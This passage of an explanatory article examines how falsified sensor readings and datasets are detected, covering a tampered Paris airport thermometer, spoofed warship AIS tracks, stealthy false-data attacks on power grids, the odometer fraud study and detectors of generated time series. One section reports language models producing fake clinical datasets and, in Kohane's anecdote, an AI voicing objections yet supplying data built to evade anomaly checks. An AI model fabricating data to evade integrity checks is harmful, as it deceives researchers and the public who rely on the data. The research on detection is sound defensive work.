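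Comparing the airport's readings with those of neighbouring stations is more informative. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded a similar change. An analyst can subtract the average change at those stations from the change at the airport, which removes the effect of permanent differences, such as altitude, and of any warming across the whole region. If temperatures at the neighbouring stations stayed level on 15 April, the whole 5 °C change at the airport remains unexplained. This doesn't prove fabrication, since some weather is very local, but it identifies a reading to investigate.

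### What the humidity can show

Hallali also said that humidity fell abruptly during the second jump. Warm air from a heater would have this effect. Relative humidity is the water vapour in the air as a percentage of the most the air can hold at its temperature, and air at 21.9 °C can hold about 36% more than air at 16.9 °C. Without added moisture, a relative humidity of 60% would fall to about 44%.

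The fall in humidity therefore agrees with the rise in temperature, and a program that checks one against the other would not reject either. The fall is also a clue to how any tampering was done. Someone who changed only the temperature figure in the station's data would have left the humidity figure alone, unless the station calculates one from the other. Heating the air around the instruments would change both. A gust of warm, dry wind would also change both, so comparing the readings with those from neighbouring stations is more useful here.

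### The bets and the investigation

One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18 °C would not be the highest temperature on 15 April. Ta Nea reports that Bubblemaps, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, found a trader who had bought such a bet shortly before the jump and earned 180 times the stake. That price implied a probability of about 0.6%. The winner of roughly $14,000 on 6 April had opened the account a few days earlier.

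The timing is suspicious, but it isn't enough to identify a culprit. Someone who bets on very unlikely outcomes every day will occasionally win, and a trader who watches live readings could bet moments after a jump. Total betting on the two days was also more than double the usual volume, but some of those bets may have been placed after the jumps. To rule out these explanations, investigators would need the exact times of the bets and the traders' earlier losses.

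Météo-France told DL News that its complaint to the airport police rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the sensor data, but it has not said publicly what it found. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that members of a French weather forum suggested a battery-powered hairdryer. Hallali also thought a heating device near the sensor was the probable cause. But nobody has established this, and Euronews (2026) describes the hairdryer as an unverified online rumour.

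The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. On 17 July, ANJ wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". Polymarket told the regulator that it was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit. No arrest, charge or official finding appears to have been made public, so it is still unclear whether anyone tampered with the thermometer and, if so, how.

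Polymarket switched its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget Airport on 19 April and, Ta Nea reports, did not reverse the payouts. The new bets still depend on one station. An average of five stations would be harder to manipulate, but raising one station's reading by 5 °C would still raise the average by 1 °C, enough to change the outcome of many bets. If the bets used the median of the five instead, a forger would have to change the readings of at least three stations to move the result far.

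### Warships that were not there

Satellites allow a stronger comparison for ships. In 2021, the analysts at Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth who had noticed the simulated sailing races began investigating false warship tracks. The Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* had reported that AIS data showed nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions, south of Karlskrona, were false.

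The false tracks at first looked the same as real ones. But AIS messages contain much more than the position, course, speed and identity shown on another ship's display. They also carry information that transmitters exchange to coordinate their broadcasts. In the full messages, the analysts found a pattern specific to the false tracks. Global Fishing Watch does not describe the pattern, which is sensible because a forger who knew it could remove it.

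A search of the worldwide AIS database found the same pattern in tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. Apparently only antennas on shore had received these positions, although satellites also collect AIS messages. The lack of satellite reception is weak evidence that a single position is false, since satellites miss many messages in crowded waters, but it is stronger evidence when it holds for many tracks. A receiver in Gdynia, Poland, had supposedly picked up one position near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away and far out of range. Other false positions came through receivers close to the ships' reported locations.

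The analysts then looked for the ships in images from two European satellite missions. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud, and images most places in Europe about every other day. It reliably shows ships longer than 50 metres, though rough seas can interfere. Sentinel-2 takes more detailed optical images, but less often, and cloud can block them.

On 18 September 2020, AIS data showed the American survey ship USNS Bruce C. Heezen in the North Sea. A radar image from that time shows two Norwegian trawlers nearby, 27 and 35 metres long, but not the 100-metre survey ship. The false track continued into the Baltic on 23 September. Four days later, the ship sent a normal AIS message from off Virginia, which it could not have reached from the Baltic in that time.

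A day before the Heezen image, AIS showed the 283-metre aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth about 20 miles off Ireland with five other British, Dutch and Belgian warships. An optical image shows none of the six. Photographs and news reports showed them in port elsewhere.

The analysts confirmed false tracks for 15 vessels from seven countries in this way. They also checked the same vessels at times when their AIS messages were normal, and each time a ship appeared at the reported position. Without this control, the missing ships might only have meant that the satellites or the analysts were bad at finding warships.

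If the 15 cases were a random sample of the flagged vessels, finding no ship in any of them would mean, with 95% confidence, that at least about 82% of the flagged vessels had false tracks. The real uncertainty is larger because some cases are related, such as the six ships off Ireland. Many tracks also had no satellite image from the right time. For example, the destroyer USS Roosevelt seemed to enter Russian waters near Kaliningrad only briefly, and no image was available.

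The analysts never learned who made the tracks or how the false positions got into the data from shore antennas. The tracks mostly appeared where warships would be expected to use AIS, which suggests that someone took care to make them plausible. In June 2021, AIS showed HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odessa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea while a live webcam showed both docked in Odessa. A few days later HMS Defender did sail past Crimea, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots. A false track at that moment could have made the ship's course look much more threatening.

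### Matching ships and images automatically

Researchers have since automated much of this matching to find ships that do not broadcast. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used neural networks to find vessels in Sentinel-1 images from 2017 to 2021 and compared them with AIS data. They estimated that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Researchers can also reverse the comparison to look for AIS tracks that match no ship in the images.

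A program first finds bright objects on the water in a satellite radar image, then uses the AIS messages sent before and after the image to estimate where each ship was when the satellite passed. Long gaps between messages make this estimate less certain. Radar also shifts the apparent position of moving ships. In a Sentinel-1 image, a ship moving towards or away from the satellite at about 10 knots can appear several hundred metres from its true position. The program corrects for this shift and pairs each object with the most likely track.

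When the program finds no ship matching a track, the track may be false, or the program may have missed the ship. Suppose it misses 5% of the ships that are present, and one track in 1,000 is false. Only about 2% of the tracks with no matching ship would then be false. If the program finds no match in any of three images, about 89% of such tracks would be false, provided that the misses are independent. Rough weather or an unusual hull could cause repeated misses, so a person should still examine the images before accusing anyone.

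### Measuring disagreement

Programs that compare many sensors usually express the relationship between them as

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the list of unknown quantities, *e* is the noise, and *H* is a table of numbers that converts the unknown quantities into the readings they should produce. If all sensors have equally large independent errors, the usual best estimate of *x* is the one that makes the sum of squared differences between actual and expected readings as small as possible:

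*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*

The *residuals* are the remaining differences, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, a common test adds up the squared residuals and divides by *σ*²:

*J* = Σ *rᵢ*² / *σ*²

For genuine readings with normally distributed noise, the average value of *J* is the number of readings minus the number of unknown quantities. The readings fail the test if *J* is above a limit chosen to give an acceptable false positive rate.

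If three thermometers measure the same air, each with a noise of 0.1 °C, the one unknown is the temperature, and its best estimate is the average of the readings. For a false positive rate of 1%, the limit for *J* is 9.21.

| Readings (°C) | Estimate | Residuals | *J* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 2 | Passes |
| 13.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 11.0 | 2.0, −0.9, −1.1 | 602 | Fails |
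| 13.0, 13.1, 9.9 | 12.0 | 1.0, 1.1, −2.1 | 662 | Fails |
| 13.0, 13.1, 12.9 | 13.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 2 | Passes |

Adding 3 °C to one thermometer's reading makes it fail the test by a wide margin. Adding about 0.3 °C would still pass and would raise the estimate by about 0.1 °C, so the test limits how far someone can shift the estimate by falsifying one thermometer, but it doesn't prevent small changes. If two thermometers are false, the test still detects a conflict, but the correct thermometer has the largest residual, so a program that removes the worst reading and tries again would delete the only correct one. If all three are 3 °C too high, the residuals do not change and the test cannot detect the error.

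Sensors can agree on a wrong reading even when nobody has forged the data. Three thermometers in the same badly ventilated box would all read too high on a sunny day, so adding more sensors helps only if they don't share a cause of error. In a sparsely covered region, false weather stations could also outnumber the real ones in a check that compares each station with its neighbours.

### Errors that cancel out

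Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same problem affects power grids. Operators measure the power flowing through lines and junctions, estimate the condition of the whole grid, and use the residuals to reject bad readings. The researchers considered an attacker who adds an error *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any change the attacker wants to make to the estimate. The new estimate is *x̂* + *c*, and the new residuals are

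(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

These residuals are identical to the old ones. For the thermometers, *H* is a column of ones and *c* is 3 °C, so adding *Hc* raises every reading by 3 °C.

An attacker often doesn't need to change every meter. Suppose 50 megawatts (MW) flow into a junction, and 30 and 20 MW flow out along two lines. Changing only the incoming reading to 60 would create a mismatch of 10 MW. But if the attacker also changes the first outgoing reading to 40, the readings balance again with the second line's reading unchanged at 20. Here *x* contains the two outgoing flows, *c* is (10, 0) and *Hc* is (10, 10, 0).

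With *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always carry out such an attack. For the junction, this is 3 − 2 + 1, or two meters. The remaining *n* − 1 meters are too few to determine all *n* unknown quantities, so the attacker can change the estimate without contradicting their readings. Fewer meters may be enough, depending on the layout of the grid.

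Liu, Ning and Reiter tested the attack in simulations of standard test grids with up to 300 junctions. Their attacker has to control meters that may be far apart and has to know *H*, which depends on how the grid is connected and on the properties of its lines. The proof also assumes that readings depend linearly on the unknown quantities. Real power flows are only approximately linear, so an attack calculated this way leaves some residual, and larger attacks usually leave more. The proof therefore doesn't show that such an attack would be easy to carry out.

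### Protecting some of the sensors

Bobba, Rogers and colleagues proved in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) that operators can prevent hidden attacks without protecting every meter. They only need to protect a set of meters whose readings determine the condition of the whole grid. A hidden attack adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is the error it causes in the estimated condition of the grid. If the attacker can't change the protected readings, *Hc* must be zero for each of those meters. Because their readings determine the grid's condition, *c* must then be zero too, so no hidden attack is possible.

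At the junction, the operator would have to protect any two of the three meters, but only one thermometer needs protection. If a fourth, protected thermometer reads 10.0 °C while the other three read 13.0, 13.1 and 12.9 °C, *J* is 677 and the conflict is obvious. The protected thermometer also has the largest residual, so the operator has to remember which one to trust.

The protection needed depends on the attack. Signing readings can stop someone from changing them on the way to the operator, but not from warming the thermometer. Guarding against that requires a fence, a camera or a second thermometer somewhere the forger can't easily reach.

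Independent measurements can also expose false readings, but only if the forger can't tamper with the sources they rely on. Some grid instruments measure the timing of the voltage directly instead of power flows, so an attacker who changes the power readings must also change these to avoid detection. But many of these instruments get their time from satellite navigation signals, and an attacker could make their readings wrong by forging those signals.

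### Changes over time

The basic residual test only compares readings from one moment. An operator can also predict the next set of readings from earlier ones and investigate any sudden departure from the prediction. If the three thermometers all jump by 3 °C between two readings, this check catches the change even though their residuals stay the same. A forger could instead raise all three by 0.1 °C an hour for 30 hours. Each step would look like ordinary weather, though the total rise might eventually conflict with a forecast or a distant station's readings.

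Some grid operators could also deliberately change *H* by using devices that alter the electrical properties of power lines. An attacker who still uses the old *H* will then usually leave a residual. This defense works only until the attacker learns the new values, and some attacks may avoid it by affecting only parts of the grid that the devices don't change.

A forger can also replay old readings. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the malware Stuxnet recorded normal sensor values at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and played them back to the control system during an attack. Such readings agree with each other because they are real values recorded at the same time. Operators could expose them by checking a measurement that the malware did not control, or by deliberately changing the equipment and seeing whether the readings changed to match.

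### Can a program learn to recognise the attacks?

Researchers can train a classifier on normal readings and simulated attacks instead of setting the limits by hand. Ozay, Esnaola and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid*, found that such classifiers could detect attacks better than methods based on residuals. This is consistent with the result of Liu, Ning and Reiter, whose attack leaves the residuals unchanged but changes the estimate. The new estimate may describe an unusual condition, such as heavy demand in the middle of the night, which a classifier can learn to recognize as rare.

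Later detectors use neural networks that also account for the connections between parts of the grid. Boyaci, Narimani and colleagues, in *Joint Detection and Localization of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids Using Graph Neural Networks* (2022), trained one both to detect attacks and to locate them. An operator could then send someone to the affected meters.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated attacks on standard test grids, so a high score may partly measure how well the detector recognises the researchers' own method of making attacks. A forger could base false readings on the grid's actual condition at the same hour a week earlier and add realistic noise, and no classifier could reliably tell a single set of such readings from a genuine one. Testing a detector on kinds of attack it was not trained on would give a better idea of how it would perform in use.

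False alarms are a problem here too, because real attacks are rare. With a false positive rate of 1%, an operator who checks the readings every five minutes would get about three false alarms a day. Operators would probably start to ignore the alarms unless they had a quick way to verify them, such as a protected meter nearby.

### Real events that look false

On 22 January 1943, a warm wind from the Black Hills raised the temperature in Spearfish, South Dakota, from −4 to 45 °F in two minutes, according to the US National Weather Service. The rise would exceed the MADIS limit of 35 °F in an hour, and comparing the reading with those from nearby stations would not have helped much, because places a few miles apart had very different temperatures that day.

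A check against past extremes is most likely to reject new records, which are the readings that matter most. In June 2021 the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above the previous Canadian record. Many other stations in the region also recorded exceptional heat, and their agreement is much better evidence of whether the reading was real than its distance from the old record. A single station in a remote valley might have had no nearby readings to support it.

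A comparison with an independent sensor can mislead if that sensor is wrong. In the 1980s, NASA's software flagged satellite readings of very low ozone over Antarctica as suspect. According to Pawan Bhartia, one of the NASA scientists, the team compared them with readings from an instrument at the South Pole, which were much higher, but the South Pole readings turned out to be wrong. British scientists announced the ozone hole in 1985 from their own measurements. Because NASA had flagged its low readings instead of deleting them, its scientists could later use them to map the hole.

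## Do fabricated recordings carry statistical traces?

Some fabricated recordings carry statistical traces. People who invent numbers often leave patterns that real measurements lack, and cameras and microphones add faint marks that a forger may forget to imitate. These traces matter most when no other sensor was nearby and investigators have only the file to examine. But each test relies on a mistake that a more careful forger can avoid, and researchers have tested the newest detectors of generated readings only on fakes they made themselves.

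### What digits can show

One simple test counts last digits. If every last digit is equally likely, each should end about a tenth of the *N* readings in a dataset. The usual measure of departure from this is

χ² = Σ (*O_d* − *N*/10)² / (*N*/10)

where *O_d* is the number of readings that end in digit *d*. For random digits, χ² exceeds 21.7 only 1% of the time. People who make up numbers tend to favour some digits, which raises it.

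The final digits of genuine readings can be uneven too. If a station records whole degrees Fahrenheit and an archive converts them to tenths of a degree Celsius, none of the converted values can end in .5. Readings of 70, 71 and 72 °F, for example, become 21.1, 21.7 and 22.2 °C. This genuine record would fail the test badly, while a forged one with random digits would pass. An analyst therefore has to know how the instrument and the archive round.

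First digits can help detect fabrication in data that span several orders of magnitude, such as company payments, where about 30% of genuine numbers begin with 1 (Benford's law). They don't help with July temperatures that average 25 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, because about 79% of genuine readings begin with 2.

Analysts also search for long runs of readings that occur twice. Replaying old readings, as the Stuxnet malware did, leaves exact copies unless the forger alters the values slightly. But merging two archives can also duplicate a week of genuine readings.

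### The odometer study

The best-documented use of such tests involved car mileage. A 2012 paper by Dan Ariely, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino and two other researchers claimed that people answer more honestly if they sign a promise at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In one experiment, an American car insurer asked 13,488 customers to write down the odometer readings of up to four cars. The researchers subtracted an earlier reading from each and found that people who had signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more.

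In 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data. A group of anonymous researchers had found most of this evidence. They had access to the data file because it was posted with a 2020 paper that reported a failure to replicate the original effect.

Most people drive a moderate distance and a few drive very far, so a graph of the distances should have a hump. In the file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven farther. An even spread would put about 1,349 first cars in each band of 5,000 miles, and the two highest bands contained 1,313 and 1,339. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data's cumulative distribution and the expected one, gave a p-value of 0.84 for an even spread. This means random draws from an even spread would show a gap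 at least that large 84% of the time. The average of about 25,000 miles looked unremarkable because nobody knew how long the customers had taken to drive it.

The Excel command RANDBETWEEN(0,50000) produces exactly this distribution. It would also explain why round numbers were no more common than others in the later readings. Many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000, as one would expect when people write down large numbers. Adding a random number to a reading such as 17,500 makes any ending about equally likely.

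The earlier readings also had problems. Of the 13,488 readings for first cars, exactly half were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria. For each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars, there was a Cambria customer whose four readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. Round numbers were common only in the Calibri half. Data Colada concluded that somebody had copied the Calibri rows and added a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading, perhaps to hide the copying. In a million simulations designed to make the two halves as similar as possible, they were never as similar as in the file.

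Some of these anomalies could have innocent explanations. For example, pasting numbers from another file can change the font, and a company might remove extreme distances. A combination of copying and random numbers is a more convincing explanation because it accounts for details that the analysts could check separately, such as the lack of rounding in the half that appears to be copied.

### Who made up the numbers?

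The numbers don't identify the fabricator. Data Colada lists three possibilities: Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the insurer. Ariely said he was the only author in contact with the insurer. The file's properties name him as its creator, and a version he emailed to Mazar in February 2011 contained the same mileages, so the fabrication must have happened by then. But the file's creator may have pasted in numbers that somebody else supplied.

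Ariely denies manipulating the data and says they were already flawed when he received them from a third party, according to *اقتصاد الغش يستحق الدراسة* (هارفورد, 2026), a column by the economist Tim Harford. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about who was responsible. The journal has retracted the paper. Data Colada also reported evidence of tampering in another of the paper's experiments, one that Gino supervised. She says she was falsely accused and that the anomalies have an innocent explanation. Her lawsuit against Harvard was still open in July 2026, according to Data Colada's *Fake data*.

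Spreadsheets can preserve such evidence for decades. In 2026 the journal *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 study of procrastination by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Ynet's *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* reports that the study had failed a replication and that Data Colada had found duplicated observations. Data Colada worked from spreadsheets a doctoral student received by email in 2006, according to *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026). In *An Update* (Ariely, 2026), Ariely acknowledges serious anomalies but writes that his records are insufficient to answer questions about them. Wertenbroch finds the evidence of tampering convincing and says he never had access to the data.

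### Datasets made with a language model

Whoever fabricated the odometer data apparently used a basic spreadsheet command, but a language model can use more sophisticated methods. In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4, using a tool that writes and runs statistical code, had produced a fake clinical dataset on request. The dataset compared two kinds of cornea transplant and showed an advantage for one that genuine trials had not found.

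The journal *Nature* asked two specialists at the University of Manchester to examine the dataset. They found that many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eyesight before the operation was unrelated to eyesight afterwards. One would expect no relationship between the two eyesight measurements if a program had filled each column separately with random numbers.

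In a 2025 follow-up in the same journal, Taloni and colleagues ran similar checks on new datasets from GPT-4o, and about a third of the tests showed signs of fabrication. They then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding those signs. The share fell below 5%, and some datasets passed as authentic. If each test wrongly flags about 5% of genuine data, genuine datasets would produce a similar share, so the tests could hardly distinguish them from the improved fakes.

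Kohane, in *How Culture, Incentives, and AI Challenge Scientific Integrity*, describes an informal version of the same experiment. He invented data linking researchers' citations to their withdrawn papers, and an AI program found several anomalies. When he asked it for a version that would evade detection, its response raised ethical objections, but it then produced one. The anomaly checks found nothing wrong with it. This is only one anecdote, and he does not list the checks.

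Forgers can use any published test to learn what to fix. Analysts can respond by running more tests, but this produces more false alarms. Twenty independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of genuine datasets would together flag 64% of them.

### The noise pattern of a camera

Because of small differences in manufacture, each pixel of a camera sensor responds to light slightly more or less strongly than its neighbours. The pattern changes little over time and appears in every picture the camera takes. Engineers call it *photo-response non-uniformity* and describe it approximately as

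*I* = *I*₀ + *I*₀*K* + *e*

Here *I* is the recorded image, *I*₀ is the image a perfect sensor would record, *K* contains each pixel's deviation, and *e* is all other noise. To estimate *K*, an analyst takes dozens of pictures with the same camera, subtracts a smoothed copy of each picture from the original, and averages the results. Averaging largely cancels out the scenes and the random noise but preserves *K*, which is the same in every picture. The analyst then does the same subtraction on a disputed picture and checks whether the result correlates with the estimate of *K*.

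The pattern is faint, but it can be detected because a picture has many pixels. For an unrelated camera, the correlation is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*M* for *M* independent pixels. With a million pixels, the standard deviation is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is strong evidence of a match. In a picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the same correlation could easily arise by chance.

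Heavy compression weakens the pattern, while cropping and resizing move it out of alignment. Many phones also merge several frames into one picture, which blurs the pattern. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a generator made the picture, and the method can't be used without the camera or other pictures from it. A match isn't conclusive either, because someone could estimate the pattern from photographs the camera's owner has published and add it to a fake, or display a fake on a screen and photograph it with that camera.

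### The hum of the electricity grid

Mains electricity alternates at about 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency drifts by a few hundredths of a hertz as supply and demand change, and the drift is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid. Recorders plugged into the mains and microphones near humming equipment can pick up this drift.

To date a recording, an analyst filters out everything except a narrow band around the mains frequency or a multiple of it. The analyst then measures the strongest frequency in successive windows of several seconds, which gives a series *f*(*t*), and compares it with a log *g*(*t*) of the grid's frequency. For each possible starting time *s*, the mismatch is

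*d*(*s*) = average of (*f*(*t*) − *g*(*t* + *s*))²

The starting time with the smallest mismatch is the best estimate. Long recordings give more reliable dates because a short stretch of the log may resemble many others. A sudden break in the hum can also show where somebody cut the recording.

A battery-powered recorder in a forest may pick up no hum, and phones and audio compression often remove low frequencies, so real and generated birdsong can both lack the hum. Someone could also remove the original hum and add a different one copied from a log. If a person plays a generated sound through a loudspeaker and records it indoors, the new recording may contain a genuine hum. That hum can be used to date the re-recording, but not to determine whether a bird sang.

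### Generated satellite images

In *Deep fake geography?* (2021), Bo Zhao and colleagues used a generative network to redraw parts of Tacoma, Washington, in the style of Seattle or Beijing. They found that the fakes differed from real satellite images in colour, texture and fine detail, and that a classifier could use these differences to recognise most of the fakes. We can infer little from this about newer generators, which may leave different traces.

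A satellite's original data contains more evidence than the picture people share online. Sentinel-2, one of the satellite missions used to look for the missing warships, measures 13 bands of light, many of them invisible. It records the bands at slightly different moments, so a flying aircraft appears in a different place in each. An ordinary image generator produces only red, green and blue, but a convincing forgery of the full data would need realistic values for water, crops and buildings in every band.

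A screenshot doesn't include the other bands. If it supposedly came from Sentinel-2, anyone can check the public archive for the original. Pictures from commercial satellites are harder to check because the company may charge for the original or restrict access to it.

### Does a generated series lose its noise?

Someone can also invent sensor readings with a forecasting model. Large models trained on many kinds of measurements can continue a series from a source they have never seen. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that such a continuation becomes less and less uncertain, and use this to build a detector.

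Their main experiments use Chronos, a model that assigns a probability to each of about 4,000 possible values for the next reading. It chooses a value, adds it to the series, and uses the longer series to predict the following one. Hou and colleagues divide each reading into a predictable part *T* and noise *n*:

*X*_t = *T*_t + *n*_t

They assume that the variance of the noise is always a weighted average of its recent variances. Forecasting programs usually narrow the model's distribution before choosing a value, for example by excluding unlikely values, because this reduces the average error. If narrowing multiplies the variance by *γ*, the model's next variance is

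*σ*_t² = Σ *α*_i *γ* *σ*²_(t−i)

where the weights *α*_i add up to 1. If *γ* is below 1, the variance shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, in which only the previous reading counts, the variance after *t* steps is *γ*^t times the original. With *γ* = 0.95, thermometer noise of 0.20 °C falls to about 0.04 °C after 64 readings.

The proof applies to an ideal model that has learned the true distribution of the readings, and it requires *γ* to be below 1. Hou and colleagues justify a value below 1 by showing that narrowing the distribution makes forecasts more accurate. But a forger wants realistic readings and may not care about forecast accuracy. If the forger draws from the full distribution, *γ* is 1 and the proof no longer implies that the noise shrinks. Practical models would then accumulate errors, which might leave other traces.

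Their detector, the Uncertainty Contraction Estimator (UCE), gives the beginning of a series to Chronos and examines how widely its prediction for the next reading is spread. It repeats this with longer and longer beginnings. For a series of 64 readings, it uses only the last 16 predictions, because early ones are unstable and the narrowing is clearest near the end. The most successful version measures the spread by entropy,

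*E* = −Σ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*)

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of value *x* and the sum covers values near the average prediction. Entropy is high when many values are about equally likely. UCE averages the results and treats low entropy as a sign of generation. It therefore measures whether uncertainty is low, not whether it has fallen, and might wrongly flag a real sensor in a room with a nearly constant temperature.

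| Generated series | Datasets | AUROC | Fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, on data it had trained on | 12 | 0.855 | 44.7% |
| Chronos, on unseen data | 20 | 0.731 | 28.6% |
| Timer, another forecasting model | 9 | 0.765 to 0.833 | 28.0% to 36.6% |
| Time-MoE, another forecasting model | 9 | 0.829 to 0.957 | 32.0% to 61.1% |

The 0.855 figure covers only 12 of the 32 datasets in the main experiment. The average over all 32 is about 0.78, with about 35% of fakes caught. The results for unseen data matter more to someone checking a new archive.

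The ranges for Timer and Time-MoE cover different lengths of series. According to the theory, longer series should be easier to detect. This was broadly true of Time-MoE, whose AUROC rose from 0.829 with 96 readings to 0.950 with 720. Timer's AUROC was lower at the longest length (0.788) than at the shortest (0.833).

The appendix to the 2025 version by Hou, Zhao and colleagues shows that detection performance varied widely between datasets. On temperature data that Chronos had trained on, UCE caught 81.7% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. On an unseen weather dataset it caught only 10.8%, although its AUROC was 0.899. On quarterly data from the M4 forecasting competition, the AUROC was 0.345, which is worse than guessing, because the real series were mostly more predictable for Chronos than the fakes.

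### Why methods for text transfer poorly

Hou and colleagues also adapted existing text detectors to time series. Binoculars, which worked well on untouched machine-written text, reached an AUROC of only 0.523 on the 12 familiar datasets and 0.597 on the 20 unseen ones.

In most sentences, only a few words fit in a given position, so the probability of the chosen word is informative. But a temperature of 25.1 °C is usually almost as plausible as 25.2 °C, so the probabilities of single readings are all low and similar. A reading's probability also doesn't show how far it is from the model's prediction. For readings in tenths of a degree, if the model predicts noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the most likely reading has a probability of about 2.7%. With a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, a reading that is off by 0.4 °C has the same probability. Entropy can distinguish these cases because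 it measures the whole distribution.

Other text detectors replace some words with alternatives and check how much less probable the text becomes. The equivalent for temperatures is to change some readings slightly. Changes much smaller than the natural noise have no measurable effect, and much larger ones hide the original pattern. The right size varies between datasets.

Hou and colleagues report that DetectGPT, a detector of this kind, had an AUROC of 0.000 on the M4 quarterly data. It ranked every real series as more likely to be fake than any generated one. Reversing its scores would have separated the two perfectly, but a user would need examples already known to be real or fake to discover this.

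Text methods had some success. DetectLLM-LLR, which combines the probability of each value with its rank among the alternatives, scored 0.815 on familiar datasets and 0.705 on unseen ones, only slightly below UCE.

### Detectors with and without the generator

Diffusion models generate a whole series at once, so the argument about repeated forecasting doesn't apply to them. *Detecting Diffusion-Generated Time Series Under Generator Shift* (Soi, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of detecting the series these models generate.

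The first method, DIRE, comes from image detection and needs access to a diffusion model. It uses the model to turn a series *x* into noise step by step, then reconstructs a series *R*(*x*) from the noise. The reconstruction error is

*d*(*x*) = (*x* − *R*(*x*))²

The model should reconstruct its own output more accurately than real readings, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. A classifier uses these errors to decide whether a reading is fake.

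For the second method, Soi and colleagues trained an ordinary time-series classifier, Disjoint-CNN, directly on real and generated series. The classifier needs generated examples for training but no access to the generator when it checks a new series.

They built both detectors with a generator called SSSD, then tested them on SSSD and three newer generators. The experiment used ten datasets, including weather, electricity and exchange rates. The table gives the share of fakes caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

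| Generator | DIRE, 32 readings | DIRE, 128 readings | Classifier, 32 readings | Classifier, 128 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSSD (used to build the detectors) | 93.0% | 89.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| TSDiff | 0% | 0% | 76.5% | 52.7% |
| Diffusion-TS | 0% | 0% | 19.6% | 10.2% |
| WaveStitch | 10.0% | 2.0% | 99.2% | 73.1% |

DIRE fails under generator shift because its error measures how much a series differs from what SSSD would produce. Series from other generators often differ from SSSD's output about as much as real readings do, so the errors overlap. Reconstruction works better for images partly because one large generator, Stable Diffusion, resembles many others closely enough to serve as a reference. According to Soi and colleagues, no time-series generator is similarly general, because each available one was trained on a fairly narrow collection.

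On unseen generators, the classifier's average F1 score was 79.2, compared with 64.9 for DIRE. F1 combines precision with the share of fakes caught, and 100 is perfect. If half the test series are fake, a program that flags everything scores 66.7, so DIRE's score is no evidence that it detects anything. The classifier's detection rate at a fixed false positive rate is more informative than its F1 score. It caught 57.2% of fakes on average while wrongly flagging 1% of real series, but the rate varied widely between generators. Diffusion-TS, which generally produced the most realistic series, was by far the hardest to detect.

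Longer series from unseen generators were harder to detect, even though the classifier still recognised nearly all of SSSD's output. The best possible detector can't do worse with more readings, because it could ignore the extra ones. The classifier probably learned features of long SSSD series that other generators don't share.

### Have these detectors caught a real forgery?

Hou's team tested its detector only on the output of three forecasting models, and Soi's team tested only on the output of four diffusion models. Neither team tested readings that somebody had fabricated and passed off as real, or fakes that someone had altered afterwards by rounding the values or adding noise. Soi's team leaves open whether a classifier trained on one dataset would work on another, which a curator would need to know before using it on readings from a new source.

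Even if the published results held in practice, a curator could not rely on these detectors alone. Suppose 100 of an archive's 10,000 series are fake. At a false positive rate of 1%, Soi's classifier would flag about 57 fakes and 99 genuine series. At the same false positive rate, UCE would flag about 29 fakes and 99 genuine series, based on its detection rate for unseen datasets.

Digit and distribution tests have a better record in this respect because they have exposed data that someone had actually presented as genuine, though the fabricators were probably careless.

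Tracks from the 15 warships with confirmed false tracks would make a fairer test of the newer detectors, because genuine tracks of the same ships also exist. Researchers could adapt a detector to ship movements, give it both kinds of track without labels, and count its mistakes. Fifteen vessels are too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%, but they could show whether a detector that recognises laboratory fakes also recognises those made by somebody else.

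## Can marking data at its source settle whether it is real?

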